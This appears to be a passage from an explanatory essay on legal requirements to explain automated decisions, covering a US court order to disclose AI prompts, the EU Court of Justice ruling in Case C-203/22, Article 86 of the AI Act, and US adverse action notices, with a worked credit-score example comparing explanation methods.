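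The district court paused the order while it considered the foundation's objection. *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (Donovan, 2026) reports that District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order on November 20, 2026. According to *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26, 2026), the judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

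A missing record matters here because an expert can't answer questions about documents that a filter removed before she saw them. The prompts would show what the team asked for, but not whether GPT-4o applied the request correctly to each document. To test that, someone could read a random sample of the rejected documents. If more than 1% of them were relevant, a sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none. A sample with no relevant documents would therefore be good evidence that the filter missed few, although even a few could be important in a lawsuit. This check requires a list of the rejected documents, but not an explanation of the model or a complete set of prompts.

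### What EU law requires a company to explain

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like this. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not provided this information, and another asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

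In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-203/22 that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement, because it is not concise or intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

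The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. These rules limit secrecy but do not address the complexity of the model itself.

The press release does not discuss whether a post-hoc explanation would satisfy the ruling. A small example helps to show what is at stake. Suppose that a credit agency calculates

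score = 700 − 60 × B × H − 40 × M

where B means high credit card balances, H a short credit history and M a missed payment. Each is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and a lender accepts anyone who scores at least 650. One applicant has all three problems, scores 600 and gets a refusal. The agency could explain this in several ways.

| Explanation | What the applicant would read | Is it accurate? |
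|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | High balances cost 30 points. | No. They cost 60 points with a short history and nothing without one. |
| SHAP values | Compared with someone who has none of these problems, you lost 30 points for balances, 30 for history and 40 for the missed payment. | Yes, as a way of dividing up 100 points, but not as a prediction of what a change would do. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With lower balances, you would have scored 660 and the lender would have accepted you. | Yes, but it omits the missed payment. |
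| The rule in words | High balances together with a short history cost 60 points, and a missed payment costs 40. | Yes. |

The surrogate seems to fail the Court's test because the agency never applied the rule the surrogate describes. SHAP values come from running the real model. But this applicant might add back 30 points for the balances, get 630 and wrongly conclude that paying off the cards would not be enough.

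The counterfactual explanation closely matches the Court's suggestion about different data, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again. One counterfactual doesn't fully describe how the agency used the applicant's data, but several would come closer. Here, two more would show that a longer history would also have been enough and that a clean payment record would not have been.

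Only the last explanation states the principles that the agency applied, and the agency can give it because its formula is short. With an opaque model, nobody can put the rule into words. Read strictly, the ruling would therefore bar opaque models from such decisions. The Court's interest in how different data would have changed the result suggests a milder reading, under which a company could comply by listing the data it used and providing accurate counterfactuals. Even then, an approximate formula would not be enough unless the company checked that it was right about the person who asked.

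Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a further right to ask an organization that used certain high-risk AI systems for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check which date applies.

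Article 86 covers systems for credit scoring and emergency triage, among others, but may not cover a risk score on an ordinary ward. It also requires a somewhat different explanation from the one the GDPR ruling requires. A hospital could explain a model's role by saying that the alarm prompted an examination and that the doctor recommended the move because of what the examination found. That would be useful to the patient, and the hospital wouldn't have to explain the model itself.

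### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders that refuse an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues argue that the regulation and the purposes of the underlying law require these reasons to accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. On this view, Hadfield's standard would be too lax, because a legitimate reason must also have counted against the applicant.

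A lender with an opaque model therefore has to choose an explanation method and turn its results into a short list of reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by a US bank that uses baseline Shapley values, a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with a single reference applicant. The procedure selects the reasons with the highest average value for a notice of a fixed length.

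In the credit example, suppose the reference is someone with none of the three problems and the notice has room for two reasons. The missed payment has a value of 40, and the other two have 30 each. Either pair that includes the missed payment averages 35, while high balances and short history average 30. The procedure would therefore always list the missed payment along with one of the other two.

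That choice is strange from the applicant's point of view, because without the missed payment the score would have been 640 and the lender would still have refused. Removing either of the other problems would have led to acceptance. Ranking the reasons by how much the score would rise without each one gives 60 points for high balances, 60 for short history and 40 for the missed payment, which puts the missed payment last instead of first.

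Both rankings accurately describe something about the model, so a duty to be accurate doesn't settle which one belongs in the notice. An interpretable model wouldn't settle it either, since anyone can already read this formula in full. The lender has to decide what "principal" means when two factors matter only in combination. If the notice is meant to help people get credit later, the second ranking is more useful. The lender could also state the combination as one reason, "high card balances together with a short credit history", which would come first because it accounts for 60 of the 100 lost points.

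The choice matters if the applicant finds a mistake in the credit record. Suppose the payment recorded as missed was actually on time. An applicant who received the bank's version of the notice might spend weeks correcting the entry, apply again and get another refusal. Before starting, the applicant could ask the lender to rerun the score without the missed payment. The lender could also run this test for each reason before sending the notice, and tell the applicant whether correcting that entry alone would have changed the decision.
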